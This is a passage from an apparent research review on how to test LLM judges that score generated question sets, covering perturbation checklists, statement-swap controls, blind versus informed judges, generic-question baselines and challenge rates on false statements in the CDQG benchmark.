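Experimenters can create the missing contrast. *CuriousTogether* (2026) studied groups of three AI agents that discussed a task over two rounds. In one condition, the agents asked questions meant to explore uncertainty, other perspectives and overlooked assumptions. In another, each agent asked a single plain question to clarify or verify the group's reasoning. Both groups asked questions, so asking alone could not explain a difference between them. The groups with plain questions showed less exploratory diversity in stories and hypotheses.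 They also did substantially worse on social tasks, especially on reducing stereotypes and on a test of moral judgement. The experiment measured how the questions affected a discussion, not how judges scored them. To adapt it for CDQG, researchers could write a plain and an exploratory version of the same question set and have the judges score both.

Borah and colleagues' taxonomy separates generic questions from ones that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions and alternatives. In their conversation data, users tended to give more exploratory replies to the second kind. This is only an association, since users who are already exploring a subject may prompt better questions. Still, labelling questions this way could help human annotators confirm that an edit had made a question shallower without making it irrelevant.

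### One template, one criterion

The idea of damaging one quality at a time predates LLM judges. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested 25 automatic metrics on six tasks, including translation, summarisation and question generation. They created 34 *templates*, or rules for altering a text, each aimed at a single criterion. They also included neutral templates, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

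Four of the templates for generated questions work like this:

| Criterion | Alteration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Use the wrong question word | When was he born? | What was he born? |
| Answerability | Leave out the question word | When was he born? | Was he born? |
| Answerability | Turn it into a statement | Who is the director of Titanic? | The director of Titanic is James Cameron. |
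| Relevance | Let a language model fill in masked words | How could Tesla run the experiments? | How could Tesla run to the beach? |

Another relevance template changes names, nouns and verbs, so a question about Mary going to school becomes one about Raj going to the market.

Unlike Javaji and Zhu, they got a human estimate of the damage for every template. Fifteen computer science graduates with a background in language processing rated how much each kind of alteration would change a sentence, from 0 for no difference to 10 for a drastic one. Sai and colleagues rescaled these penalties to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average from 1 to get a human score for the altered text. They then compared the human drop with the metric's drop:

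$$s_c^t(e) = \big(h(\hat{p}_c^t) - h(p)\big) - \big(f_e(\hat{p}_c^t) - f_e(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original text and $\hat{p}_c^t$ is the text after applying template $t$, which targets criterion $c$. $h$ is the human score, and $f_e$ is the score from metric $e$, also between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alteration lowers a text's human score from 1 to 0.2 but lowers its metric score only from 0.9 to 0.8. The result is −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7, which means the metric score fell far too little. If a neutral alteration leaves the human score at 1 but lowers the metric score by 0.3, the result is +0.3, which means the metric score fell too much. A result of zero means that both scores changed by the same amount. CDQG's experiment provides the change in the metric score, but its analysis of the edits has no change in human scores to compare it with.

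Scores from most of the metrics barely changed when a template dropped or replaced a question word or changed a name, including scores from QBLEU4 and QROUGE, which were designed for questions. Metrics based on shared words miss such changes because "Was he born?" keeps three of the four words in "When was he born?" Correlations with human ratings had not revealed the problem. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use a pre-trained language model, were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings, yet across the six tasks they also missed simple changes that altered the meaning of a text.

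LLM judges don't depend on shared words in this way, so the failure may not carry over to them, but the design of the test does. One of its dialogue templates replaces a reply with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", which is fluent but would fit almost any conversation. The human raters penalised this heavily, but none of the metrics responded to it. CDQG lacks the equivalent for question quality, which would be a stock question that fits almost any statement.

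The human scores have a weakness because the graduates rated the templates, so every sentence altered by the same template has the same score, however badly it came out. The graduates agreed well about the templates. When Sai and colleagues repeatedly split the graduates into two random groups, the groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. But GPT-4's alterations for CDQG ranged from the colour of black holes to types of fruit under a single instruction, and one rating for the instruction would have hidden that range.

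### Grading the damage

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM judges on text damaged to different degrees. It alters characters, words or whole sentences, and longer texts get a minor and a major version of each alteration. In a news summary, for example, one alteration deletes 10 characters in the minor version and 50 in the major, and another shuffles two sentences or all of them. As in CDQG, the judge scores the original and the damaged text separately.

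For each type of damage and each criterion, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test then compares the scores. It takes the difference within each pair of texts, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. Because the test uses the order of the differences and not their average, a judge that habitually gives high scores has no built-in advantage. Wang and colleagues found this important because models differed greatly in how they scored. Some gave the originals high scores and the damaged texts moderate ones, while GPT-4 Turbo gave the originals moderate scores and the damaged texts much lower ones. The size of CDQG's drop, from 4.8 to 2.2, is therefore not a measure of how bad the questions had become.

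The benchmark also checks whether the judge lowers the right score. Ten experts voted on which criterion each type of damage should affect most, and their votes became weights. If coherence got four votes, consistency one and fluency five, the weights would be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The *discernment score* $D$ combines the weights $w_j$ with the p-values $p_j$ from the tests:

$$p = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j / p_j}, \qquad D = \log_{0.05} p$$

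A $D$ of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the usual significance threshold, and a $D$ of 2 to 0.0025. A $D$ below 1 means the judge didn't score the damaged texts significantly lower.

The weights above are less strict than they look. Suppose a judge misses the damage to coherence and fluency, with p-values of 0.5 for both, but wrongly lowers consistency, with a p-value of 0.001. The combined p-value is about 0.01 and $D$ is about 1.5, so the judge passes comfortably despite lowering the wrong score. The formula gives small p-values a lot of influence, which a weight of 0.1 reduces but doesn't remove.

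Most of the judges passed on average, but their worst results were less reassuring. On summaries of scientific articles, every model except GPT-4 Turbo scored below 1 for at least one type of damage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the specialised terminology. In translation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 often noticed that something was wrong but lowered the score for the wrong criterion. These models are now old, and none of the tasks involved generating questions, but the gap between average and worst-case results is a good reason to report each type of damage separately.

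A discernment score also doesn't measure how far the scores fell. Wang and colleagues used 100 texts per dataset, enough for a small drop to be highly significant if it is consistent enough. CDQG has nearly 2,000 statements, so almost any systematic drop would be statistically significant. Javaji and Zhu describe how far the scores fell in CDQG's noise experiment but report no significance tests.

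### Sports news in a scientific answer

D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, designed a subtle and an extreme edit for each of nine criteria. The texts were short answers to research questions. Models had written the answers from the abstracts of relevant papers, and the judges used the same 1-to-5 scale as in CDQG. For cohesion, the subtle edit swaps the last two sentences and the extreme edit shuffles all of them. For conciseness, the subtle edit repeats the last sentence in other words and the extreme edit adds a redundant sentence after every sentence. For both relevance and correctness, the subtle edit adds sentences from a related answer and the extreme edit adds unrelated sports news.

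One judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, still gave answers more than 4 out of 5 for correctness when they contained sports news. In one printed example, an answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific Ocean ends with the score of an Olympic basketball final. CDQG's judges reacted strongly to similar nonsense, but GPT-4 had spoiled most of that set, while here the rest of the answer was intact. The criterion also matters, because a judge could reason that the sports result makes the answer less relevant without making its claims about nitrogen less accurate. Human ratings of the edited answers would help to settle whether the judge or the edit was at fault.

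D'Souza and colleagues then trained the model to be stricter. Training it on evaluations of undamaged answers made it even more lenient, and further training on damaged answers alone made it too strict. A mixture of both worked best. The judge then gave about 1 to answers with extreme edits and about 3 to those with subtle ones, while still scoring undamaged answers relatively high.

These figures are close to D'Souza and colleagues' training targets, which were 1 for extreme edits and at most 3 for subtle ones. So they show that a small judge can learn to detect particular kinds of damage, but not that it would detect kinds it wasn't trained on. They also don't show that 3 is the right score for an answer with its last two sentences swapped, since a good editor might barely mind the change.

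### Checking the damage by hand

The more recent *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) did check its edits. It corrupted answers by OpenAI's o3 model in four ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number for a related wrong one, and inverting a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. The edits were minimal, and the corrupted text still read naturally.

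Human annotators examined 96 of the corrupted answers. The corruption had invalidated 92.2% of the 64 answers to hard prompts, which were mostly about code and mathematics, but only 59.4% of the 32 pieces of creative writing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore left creative writing out of their main results.

Failed corruptions shrink the measured effect. If a perfect judge took two points off every damaged text, but only 59.4% of the corruptions did damage, the average drop would be about 1.2 points. A researcher who hadn't checked the corruptions might conclude that the judge was insensitive. The 92.2% figure may not hold for questions. Inverting a condition breaks a program, but changing a detail in a question may leave it just as good, so the rate for questions could be closer to the rate for creative writing. The samples were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the hard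 prompts runs from roughly 83% to 97%.

The same study tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger judge than any of CDQG's, on these subtle corruptions. When Gemini compared an original answer directly with its corrupted version, it chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of corruption. A recent judge can therefore detect small, fluent errors when the two texts are otherwise almost identical.

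The judge did much worse when the texts differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise the corrupted answers, once with feedback that explained the error and once without. They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, so the right verdict was known. Another automated check was used to identify the successful revisions, and it agreed well with human annotators on the corrupted answers. The judge preferred the repaired answer in only 54.6% of 205 cases for revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, and in 80.9% of 574 cases for those by the smaller Qwen3-8B. The remaining cases include both ties and wrong choices.

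Revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that such changes biased the judge. Question sets from GPT-4 and Phi-2 also differ in wording, length and order. A judge that reliably detects one spoiled question in an otherwise unchanged set could therefore still rank the two models by style.

The judges also did worse on errors that were hard for models to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the same error without help, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. If something similar holds for questions, a model that would not think to ask where the √3 comes from may also give little credit to a model that does.

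## Changing the statement the judge sees

A judge can reject "What are the different types of fruit?" from a list about black holes without reading the statement, because the other questions reveal the topic. Damaging the questions therefore can't show whether a judge uses the statement. A more direct test is to compare $J(S, Q)$ with $J(S', Q)$, where only the statement changes.

Experimenters can change the statement in three ways:

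| Change | What the judge reads | Relevance score from a judge that uses the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The questions alone | Uncertain, since the judge has to guess |
| Swap it | The questions and another item's statement | Much lower, if the questions were specific |
| Bury it | The questions and the true statement, labelled, among irrelevant ones | About the same |

Removing the statement tests whether the judge uses it at all. But five questions about zeolites reveal most of the topic, so a judge could guess roughly what the statement was and return the usual score. A judge might also lower its score just because part of the prompt is missing.

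Swapping in a different statement avoids both problems. The prompt keeps its form, and if the experimenter picks a statement of similar length, little changes except how well the questions fit. Placing the original statement among others tests whether the judge can find the right text and ignore the rest. The statement needs a label because otherwise the prompt doesn't identify which statement the questions belong to.

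Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a swap of this kind before most work on LLM judges appeared. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, they had GPT-4 review thousands of papers and counted how many of its comments matched those of a human reviewer. To check whether the reviews were generic, they shuffled them among papers from the same journal and category. The share of matching comments fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for the Nature family of journals, and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

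The matching comments were clearly about particular papers. But more than two thirds of GPT-4's comments on the Nature papers didn't match a given reviewer's even before the shuffle, and the shuffle doesn't test whether those were specific to a paper. Some may well have been generic. GPT-4 was about twice as likely as the human reviewers to ask for experiments on more datasets, a request that suits many machine-learning papers.

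### Judges without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who work at the company Hosho, tried all three changes in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), using LLM judges that looked for errors in answers and summaries. A "blind" judge saw the text without its source material, while an "informed" judge saw both. The rest of the prompt was identical.

One of their examples shows why the source matters. A user wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to build an extra storey. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. The blind judge examined this reply three times and found nothing wrong with it, understandably, since it is fluent and suitably cautious. The informed judge flagged it because one of the passages gave a price range per square foot.

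The cleanest numbers come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled according to whether a document supports them. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 of these claims to three judges and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing document, since the three judges scored within 0.022 of each other without it, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

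On a set of news summaries called FRANK, the blind judge, which did not have the article, flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones. A judge that never received the statement might likewise return a full set of confident relevance scores, and nobody could tell from the scores that the statement was missing.

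For the swap, the researchers used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the errors. They replaced each answer's source with a source of the same length from another item with the same kind of task.

| Source that the judge saw | Share of marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another item's | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The true one | 0.923 | 7.5 |

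The surprise is in the first column of numbers. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that a wrong source would leave the share of errors found within three points of its level with no source, and it rose by 15. Anyone who measured only that share would conclude that a wrong document helps. In fact, the judge had started flagging more text in general, and some of the extra flags happened to land on real errors. (Another language model decided which complaints matched which errors, so these figures are less secure than those from LLM-AggreFact.)

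A wrong statement is therefore not equivalent to a missing one, and a question-quality benchmark should test both. If a judge uses the statement, its relevance scores should be highest with the true statement, lowest with a wrong one, and probably somewhere in between with none. A judge that lowers its scores equally for a missing statement and a wrong one might only be reacting to an odd prompt.

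Adding irrelevant documents alongside the true source did much less damage. The share of errors found fell from 0.923 to 0.903 with two irrelevant documents, 0.887 with five, and 0.873 with ten. The judge kept about 85% of its gain from the source, although Kumar and colleagues had expected it to lose at least half.

Which source sentences the judge saw mattered more than how much of the source it saw. In a related experiment, the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, and found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, its false alarms nearly tripled.

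These experiments are about errors in answers and summaries, so applying their lesson to question quality is an inference. The relevance of a question is a matter of degree, unlike the fairly definite error of an unsupported claim. CDQG's statements are also single sentences, so its judges have much less to search through than they would in a news article. The general contrast between blind and informed judges seems more likely to carry over than any particular figure. Kumar and colleagues' own theory had a mixed record at predicting figures, with 32 of the 81 predictions they tested meeting the thresholds they had set in advance.

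### What the judge already believes

Another failed prediction is more relevant to benchmarks of questions. HaluEval QA pairs each question with a correct answer and an invented one. The blind judge saw the question and an answer but not the supporting facts. Kumar and colleagues expected it to do worse without the question, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer, close to the 15% it flagged when it had the facts.

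They argue that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark down any answer that differed. This is plausible but unproven, because the prompt's wording changed along with the question. On RAGTruth, adding the question made little difference.

A human-written reference answer could also mislead a judge. On the FRANK summaries, showing the judge a human-written summary alongside the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. A good summary leaves out many true things, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. A reference did help on HaluEval QA, where each question has one right answer.

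Question sets resemble summaries in this respect, because one statement can prompt many good question sets. A judge trained on many introductions to zeolites may have learned a fairly fixed set of questions that a beginner should ask about them. It might then score a question set by how closely it matches those questions, and use the statement mainly to identify the topic. This would favour textbook-like questions such as Phi-2's. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens when judges score question quality, but there is direct evidence that judges rely on their own knowledge over a text they are supposed to follow.

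Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For each question, the judge graded one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. The judges were told to go by the reference in the prompt, so after the swap they should have accepted only the answer that agreed with the replacement.

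On SciQ, a set of science questions, a random replacement of the same general type had these effects on accuracy:

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

An accuracy of about 50% probably reflects a judge that tends to reject both answers, rather than one that guesses. Rejecting both would score exactly 50%, while ignoring the reference and relying on its own knowledge would score close to zero, because the judge would accept the answer it should reject and reject the one it should accept. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most where the judge should have accepted an answer that agreed with the swapped reference, which also suggests that rejection was the main failure. GPT-4o's verdicts did depend on the reference, but it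 would not accept a reference that conflicted with its own knowledge.

When Lee and colleagues chose replacements that agreed with what a judge already believed, the problem almost disappeared. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve it. Larger models were not consistently better, though GPT-5 showed only a small drop, so not every model has this weakness. CDQG's judges were of GPT-4o's generation or older.

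In a swap test of question quality, the replacement statement should be true. If a judge sees questions about zeolites next to the claim that 5 and 6 make 55, it might lower the score because the questions don't fit or because the claim is absurd, and the experimenter couldn't tell which. The pool of replacements should therefore exclude CDQG's false statements.

### The right text or any text

When removing a text lowers the score, its content can seem to have mattered even if any similar text would have worked as well. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, September 2026) gives an example from a related problem. O'Hare had built a system that looks up a user's question in an *ontology*, a structured collection of concepts and the relations between them, and adds an extract to the prompt. The experiment changes what the answering model sees, not what the judge sees, but the same set of comparison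 texts would work equally well for testing a judge.

There were five versions of the extract:

- the true extract for the question
- the same extract with its sentences shuffled
- the same extract with the names of its main concepts masked
- the extract for a different question
- "fluent noise", made of random sections from the same ontology and cut to the same length

A local model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 57 questions with each version where it could. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5 against a reference. O'Hare also counted how many of each question's key names appeared in the extract.

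| Extract | Gain over no extract | Average share of key names in the extract |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.81 | 0.86 |
| Shuffled | +0.75 | 0.86 |
| Masked | +0.75 | 0.18 |
| Another question's | +0.63 | 0.29 |
| Fluent noise | +0.60 | 0.17 |

The true extract seems to add 0.81 points compared with no extract, but an extract meant for a different question added 0.63. On the questions that the model answered with both extracts, the true extract added only 0.15 points more than the mismatched one (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.45). It added 0.17 points more than fluent noise, and that interval also included zero.

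The content may still have made a difference, because the intervals are wide enough to allow an advantage of almost half a point. On the 24 questions that went deepest into the ontology's subject matter, the true extract was ahead of both substitutes by 0.61. On the 33 questions about thinly covered topics, it was slightly behind. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so O'Hare leaves the split for a larger study to test.

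Researchers who only removed the statement from a question-quality benchmark could make the same mistake that is easy to make with the figure of 0.81. If the judge's scores fell by a point, they might attribute the drop to the loss of the statement's content, even though any statement about chemistry would have kept the scores up. Comparing scores for the true statement with scores for a swapped one tests whether the content matters.

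O'Hare's last column shows that the extracts for other questions still contained 29% of the key names on average, so the "irrelevant" condition was partly relevant. Two chemistry statements can also easily share words like "compound" and "catalyst". Researchers who swap statements should report how much the replacements overlap with the originals, as O'Hare does. Otherwise, a judge that correctly gives some credit for the overlap will appear insensitive to the swap.

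### A worked swap table

The following example crosses three statements with three question sets. The statements are:

- *Adsorbents*: "Zeolites are microporous, aluminosilicate minerals used as commercial adsorbents and catalysts", from CDQG.
- *Softening*: "Zeolites can soften water by exchanging their sodium ions for calcium ions", made up for this example.
- *Cube*: the diagonal of a cube is √3 times the length of a side, also from CDQG.

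The set for Adsorbents has specific questions, such as what "microporous" means and what an aluminosilicate is. The set for Cube is also specific, and asks why the number is √3. The set for Softening has generic questions, such as "What does this mean?", "How is it used?" and "Why is it important?" The scores are invented, and represent one judge's ratings of relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. Bold marks each set's score with its own statement.

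| Question set | Adsorbents | Softening | Cube | Own score minus mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, for Adsorbents | **4.8** | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Generic, for Softening | 3.9 | **4.0** | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Specific, for Cube | 1.0 | 1.0 | **4.7** | 3.7 |

With $n$ statements, the last column is

$$D_i = J(S_i, Q_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} J(S_j, Q_i)$$

For the Adsorbents set, that is 4.8 − (2.6 + 1.0)/2 = 3.0.

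An ordinary benchmark would report only the bold scores, where the generic set is 0.8 points worse than the Adsorbents set. With only those scores, the generic set would look like the respectable work of a slightly weaker model. The differences between scores distinguish the two sets much more clearly. The generic questions score about the same whichever statement the judge sees, because they would suit almost any sentence in the dataset.

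A small difference can occur either because the questions are generic or because the judge isn't using the statement. The specific sets show which is the cause. If human readers agree that a set fits only one statement and the judge still scores it the same with all three, the judge isn't using the statement. In the example, the judge passes this test easily, so the generic set's scores are probably similar because its questions are generic. Researchers should run the test first with questions that people have checked, then with questions from the models they want to compare.

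#### Close swaps and distant swaps

The Adsorbents set lost 3.8 points when the judge saw the Cube statement but only 2.2 when it saw the other zeolite statement. The smaller loss makes sense, because asking what an aluminosilicate is would be a reasonable, if less obvious, response to a sentence about zeolites and water.

How far the replacement is from the original statement matters most for questions like Phi-2's, which are about zeolites in general. Suppose such a set scores 4.6 with Adsorbents, 4.3 with Softening and 1.0 with Cube (again invented). The score falls by just 0.3 when the replacement is also about zeolites, because the questions fit the topic and hardly depend on the sentence. Averaging the two swaps would hide this weakness, which is what made Phi-2's scores suspicious. The difference would be 4.6 − 2.65 = 1.95, which looks large only because of the low score with Cube.

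A judge that only matches topics would pass every test that replaces a chemistry statement with a mathematics one. A report should therefore give results for swaps across subjects, within a subject and within a topic in separate rows. Swaps within a topic deserve the most attention, but they are also the hardest to arrange. A dataset may contain only one statement about zeolites, for example, so someone has to write a second.

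The closest swap deletes a single detail. *ConSens* (2025) presents a metric for how far an answer depends on the text supplied with it, and tests the metric with this kind of deletion. GPT-4o wrote 657 questions, each about two consecutive sentences in an abstract, and answered them using the whole abstract. The test then compared the full abstract with a copy that lacked those two sentences. Topic and terminology were nearly the same in both, and the metric gave the two versions similar scores more often than in an easier experiment.

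In CDQG, the equivalent would be deleting "microporous" from the zeolite statement. The question about what "microporous" means should then score lower on relevance, while the score for the question about industrial applications should stay the same. One question in five would be affected, so a judge's score for the whole set might change by only a fraction of a point. Measuring that reliably would take many statements, and it may be easier to have the judge score each question separately.

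#### What should stay the same

Swapping the statement should lower the relevance score more than CDQG's other two scores, coherence and diversity. Five questions that lead from the sides of a cube to Pythagoras's theorem still follow from one another when the new statement is about zeolites, and they cover as many different aspects of cubes as before. Coherence may still fall somewhat, because its rubric includes whether the line of inquiry would help a beginner. If all three scores drop to 1 together, the judge may be repeating one overall rating instead of scoring each criterion separately.

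The full table is too large to score for a real benchmark. Pairing all 1,988 of CDQG's statements with the 1,988 question sets from one model would produce nearly four million pairs. It is enough to also judge each question set against two replacement statements, one from its own subject and one from another. This would triple the amount of judging, and a few hundred statements would be enough for a first look.

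No question-quality benchmark, CDQG included, seems to have published this control.

### Generic questions as a baseline

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) lists overly generic questions among the common failures that earlier work had identified in language models. The paper presents a dataset of about 5,000 questions meant to challenge arguments in real debates and online discussions. Annotators could reject a question as invalid for five reasons, including that it was "too general and could be applied to any text". Applying that criterion is close to doing a swap test in one's head. However, the paper reports no actual swap of the texts, and it is hard for anyone to imagine how well a question would suit thousands of other texts.

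Constant answers that ignore the input have earned high scores on some automatic benchmarks of language models. A judge might likewise give a high score to a generic question set, even with a rubric like CDQG's that refers to the specific details and concepts in the statement.

The simplest safeguard is to enter a generic question set in the benchmark as if it came from a model. Researchers write five questions such as "What does this mean?" and "How is it used?" once, attach them to every statement, and have the judges score them as usual. For CDQG, this would take as much judging as adding a ninth model and would not require swapping statements. If the generic set averaged 2 for relevance and the real models averaged 4.8, most of the score would depend on something that generic questions lack. If the generic set averaged 4.6, the real models, including GPT-4 and Phi-2, would average only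 0.2 points more than the generic questions.

A slightly better baseline inserts the topic into each question, as in "What are zeolites?", "How do zeolites work?" and "What are zeolites used for?" This only requires finding the subject of the sentence. A model that can't beat this baseline by a clear margin has not shown that it uses anything beyond the topic. Phi-2's questions about zeolites look uncomfortably similar to the baseline's.

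#### Questions that stick too closely to the text

A program could easily beat both baselines, and do very well in a swap test, without asking anything worthwhile. It could copy the whole statement into five templates, such as "What does it mean that zeolites are microporous, aluminosilicate minerals used as commercial adsorbents and catalysts?" These questions fit their own statement perfectly and no other, so a judge that used the statement could give them a difference close to the maximum.

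O'Hare found the same problem with a different measure. In one of the studies, the main score was the share of expected names that appeared in a model's answer. Ten models scored between 0.897 and 0.942 when they had the extract, while a plain copy of the extract, with no model involved, scored 0.964. O'Hare notes that this doesn't mean the models failed to reason, since a model may have to reason its way to a name that is already in the text, but the score doesn't distinguish reasoning from copying. A question-quality benchmark could include the copied templates as a third baseline. If the templates scored well on relevance, the benchmark's relevance score would have the same limitation.

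Templates can still produce useful questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that about half of the questions from the Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker provides for a particular claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also relied on a template about evidence, but more of its questions were useful because it was better at choosing which claim to question. A swap test would not measure this difference, because a question about the evidence for a trivial claim is tied to the text just as firmly as one about the claim that the whole argument rests on.

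Research questions can also be tied too closely to their source. Sinhahajari and colleagues scored questions for *source-boundedness*, which means staying too close to one background paper, dataset or metric to open up a broader line of research. LLM judges tended to overlook this problem when they scored novelty, but when the researchers asked them to score narrowness explicitly, their scores were in line with human experts' views on which questions were less obvious.

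Staying close to the text is less of a fault when a beginner is asking about a single sentence. Still, the most useful question about the zeolite statement may be why tiny pores would make a mineral a good catalyst. That question would also make some sense next to a statement about another porous catalyst, so a swap would lower its score less than that of a question about the word "aluminosilicate". Ranking models by the size of the difference would therefore favor questions tied to the statement's wording over more useful ones. The difference works better as a minimum requirement, with human readers deciding which of the questions that meet it are good.

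## Giving the question-writer a false statement

CDQG introduces its false statements before any questions are written, so they test the question-writer and not the judge. They can also look normal, unlike much of the noise that GPT-4 added to finished question sets. "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55" is false, but it is fluent, on topic and the same length as "The sum of 5 and 6 is 11".

This makes a false statement a good control for one weakness, which is picking out the topic and asking the usual questions about it. A model that does this will write much the same questions for both sums. To write different ones, it has to compare the statement with something else it knows.

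### 250 challenges in 600

Javaji and Zhu made the 587 wrong statements by altering accurate ones in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They describe the alterations as subtle, although the one involving 55 is not. They hypothesized that a model that behaves as though it already knows the subject will first ask about the statement's legitimacy.

The natural measure is the *challenge rate*, the share of statements for which a model asks at least one question that casts doubt on the statement's truth. In the later version of the paper, every model left more than half of the false statements unchallenged. The highest challenge rates were about 250 of 600 (42%), and the lowest were about 100 to 150 of 600 (17% to 25%).

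Javaji and Zhu's example of a probing question, "Are there any exceptions to this rule?", expresses only weak doubt. Someone who asks it has accepted that the rule usually holds, and a student could ask it about Ohm's law without suspecting any error. A question such as "Shouldn't that be 11?" identifies what is wrong, but a single count of challenges combines the two kinds of question.

Models write similar questions about true statements. For the correct statement about the logarithm of a product, one of Mistral's questions was about the conditions needed "for the equation to hold true". This is sensible because the rule requires positive numbers, but the same words would look like a challenge if the equation were false.

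### The missing rate on true statements

To interpret a challenge rate of 42%, we need to know how often the same model challenges true statements, which detection researchers call the *false-alarm rate*. Javaji and Zhu report the challenges to false statements but not the false-alarm rate.

The table shows three imaginary models. The last column gives the share of each model's challenges that are to false statements, if there are equal numbers of true and false statements.

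| Model | Challenge rate, false statements | Challenge rate, true statements | Difference | Challenges that fall on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 40% | 2 points | 51% |
| B | 42% | 5% | 37 points | 89% |
| C | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 95% |

Model A asks doubting questions about true statements almost as often as about false ones (40% versus 42%). When it asks one, the chance that the statement is false is only 42/(42 + 40), or 51%. With 600 statements of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference would run from about −4 to 8 points, so Model A may not be detecting falsehood at all. Model B has the same challenge rate but detects falsehood well.

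Model C would rank near the bottom by challenges to false statements, in the same range as the CDQG models that challenged the fewest, but it tells true statements from false ones much better than Model A does. Without the false-alarm rates, CDQG's counts can't show which models detected the errors most reliably, or whether any did.

Each false statement is best compared with the true statement it was made from. If a model challenges "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55" but not "The sum of 5 and 6 is 11", the difference can't come from the subject or the sentence's form. CDQG's other true statements would be a poorer match. If more of the false statements were general rules, for example, they would get more questions about exceptions for that reason alone.

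Even this comparison doesn't rule out that a model challenges whatever sounds odd, because false statements are often surprising. Some true statements also sound odd, for example, that 0.999… (repeating) equals 1. Testing the model on a set of these would show whether it challenges statements because they are false or only because they sound odd.

Annotators also have to decide which questions count as challenges. An annotator who knows that a statement is false may read doubt into "How does that work?" but see only curiosity when the same question follows a true statement. A written rule helps, as does labeling a question the same way whichever statement it follows.

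The term "false alarm" is slightly misleading, because a question that challenges a true statement can still be a good one. "How do we know that matter is composed of atoms?" is among the best questions a beginner could ask. A high false-alarm rate means that a model's challenges are poor evidence that it has noticed anything wrong, not that its questions are bad.

### A newcomer isn't supposed to know

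CDQG's prompt tells the model to act as a human newcomer, and a longer version in the appendix adds that this person has no previous knowledge of the statement. A model that follows these instructions has a good reason to accept a false statement about chemistry, since a newcomer couldn't tell that it was false.

Javaji and Zhu's hypothesis fits this reading, because they treat a challenge as a sign that the model is drawing on prior knowledge. But they also describe the wrong statements as a test of how critically a model engages with new information, which makes a challenge a success. A model that stays in its role therefore does well by the first standard and badly by the second.

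A low challenge rate could also come from a lack of knowledge. Two more conditions would help to separate the explanations. In a fresh conversation, the researchers could ask the model whether the statement is true, and they could also ask for questions about it without mentioning a newcomer. If the model calls the statement false when asked directly and challenges it only when no newcomer is mentioned, the role explains the low rate. If it calls the statement true, the low rate comes from a lack of knowledge. It would be troubling if the model identified the error when asked but wrote questions that accept the statement with or without the role.

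Researchers could keep the role if they used a false statement that contradicts itself, such as "All metals are solid at room temperature, and mercury is a metal that is liquid at room temperature". An attentive newcomer should object to this even without knowing any chemistry, so the prompt would not justify a model's failure to object.

### Two question sets about 55

Even a model that notices the error may gain nothing from mentioning it. Here are two made-up question sets for "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55". The first accepts the statement:

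- What does "sum" mean?
- What are the steps for getting 55 from 5 and 6?
- Does it matter which of the two numbers comes first?
- How would I find the sum of larger numbers?
- When would I use a sum like this in everyday life?

The second doubts it:

- What does "sum" mean here?
- If I start at 5 and count on six more, why do I reach 11?
- Could 55 be a misprint?
- Is there some other operation that turns 5 and 6 into 55?
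- How can I check a sum for myself?

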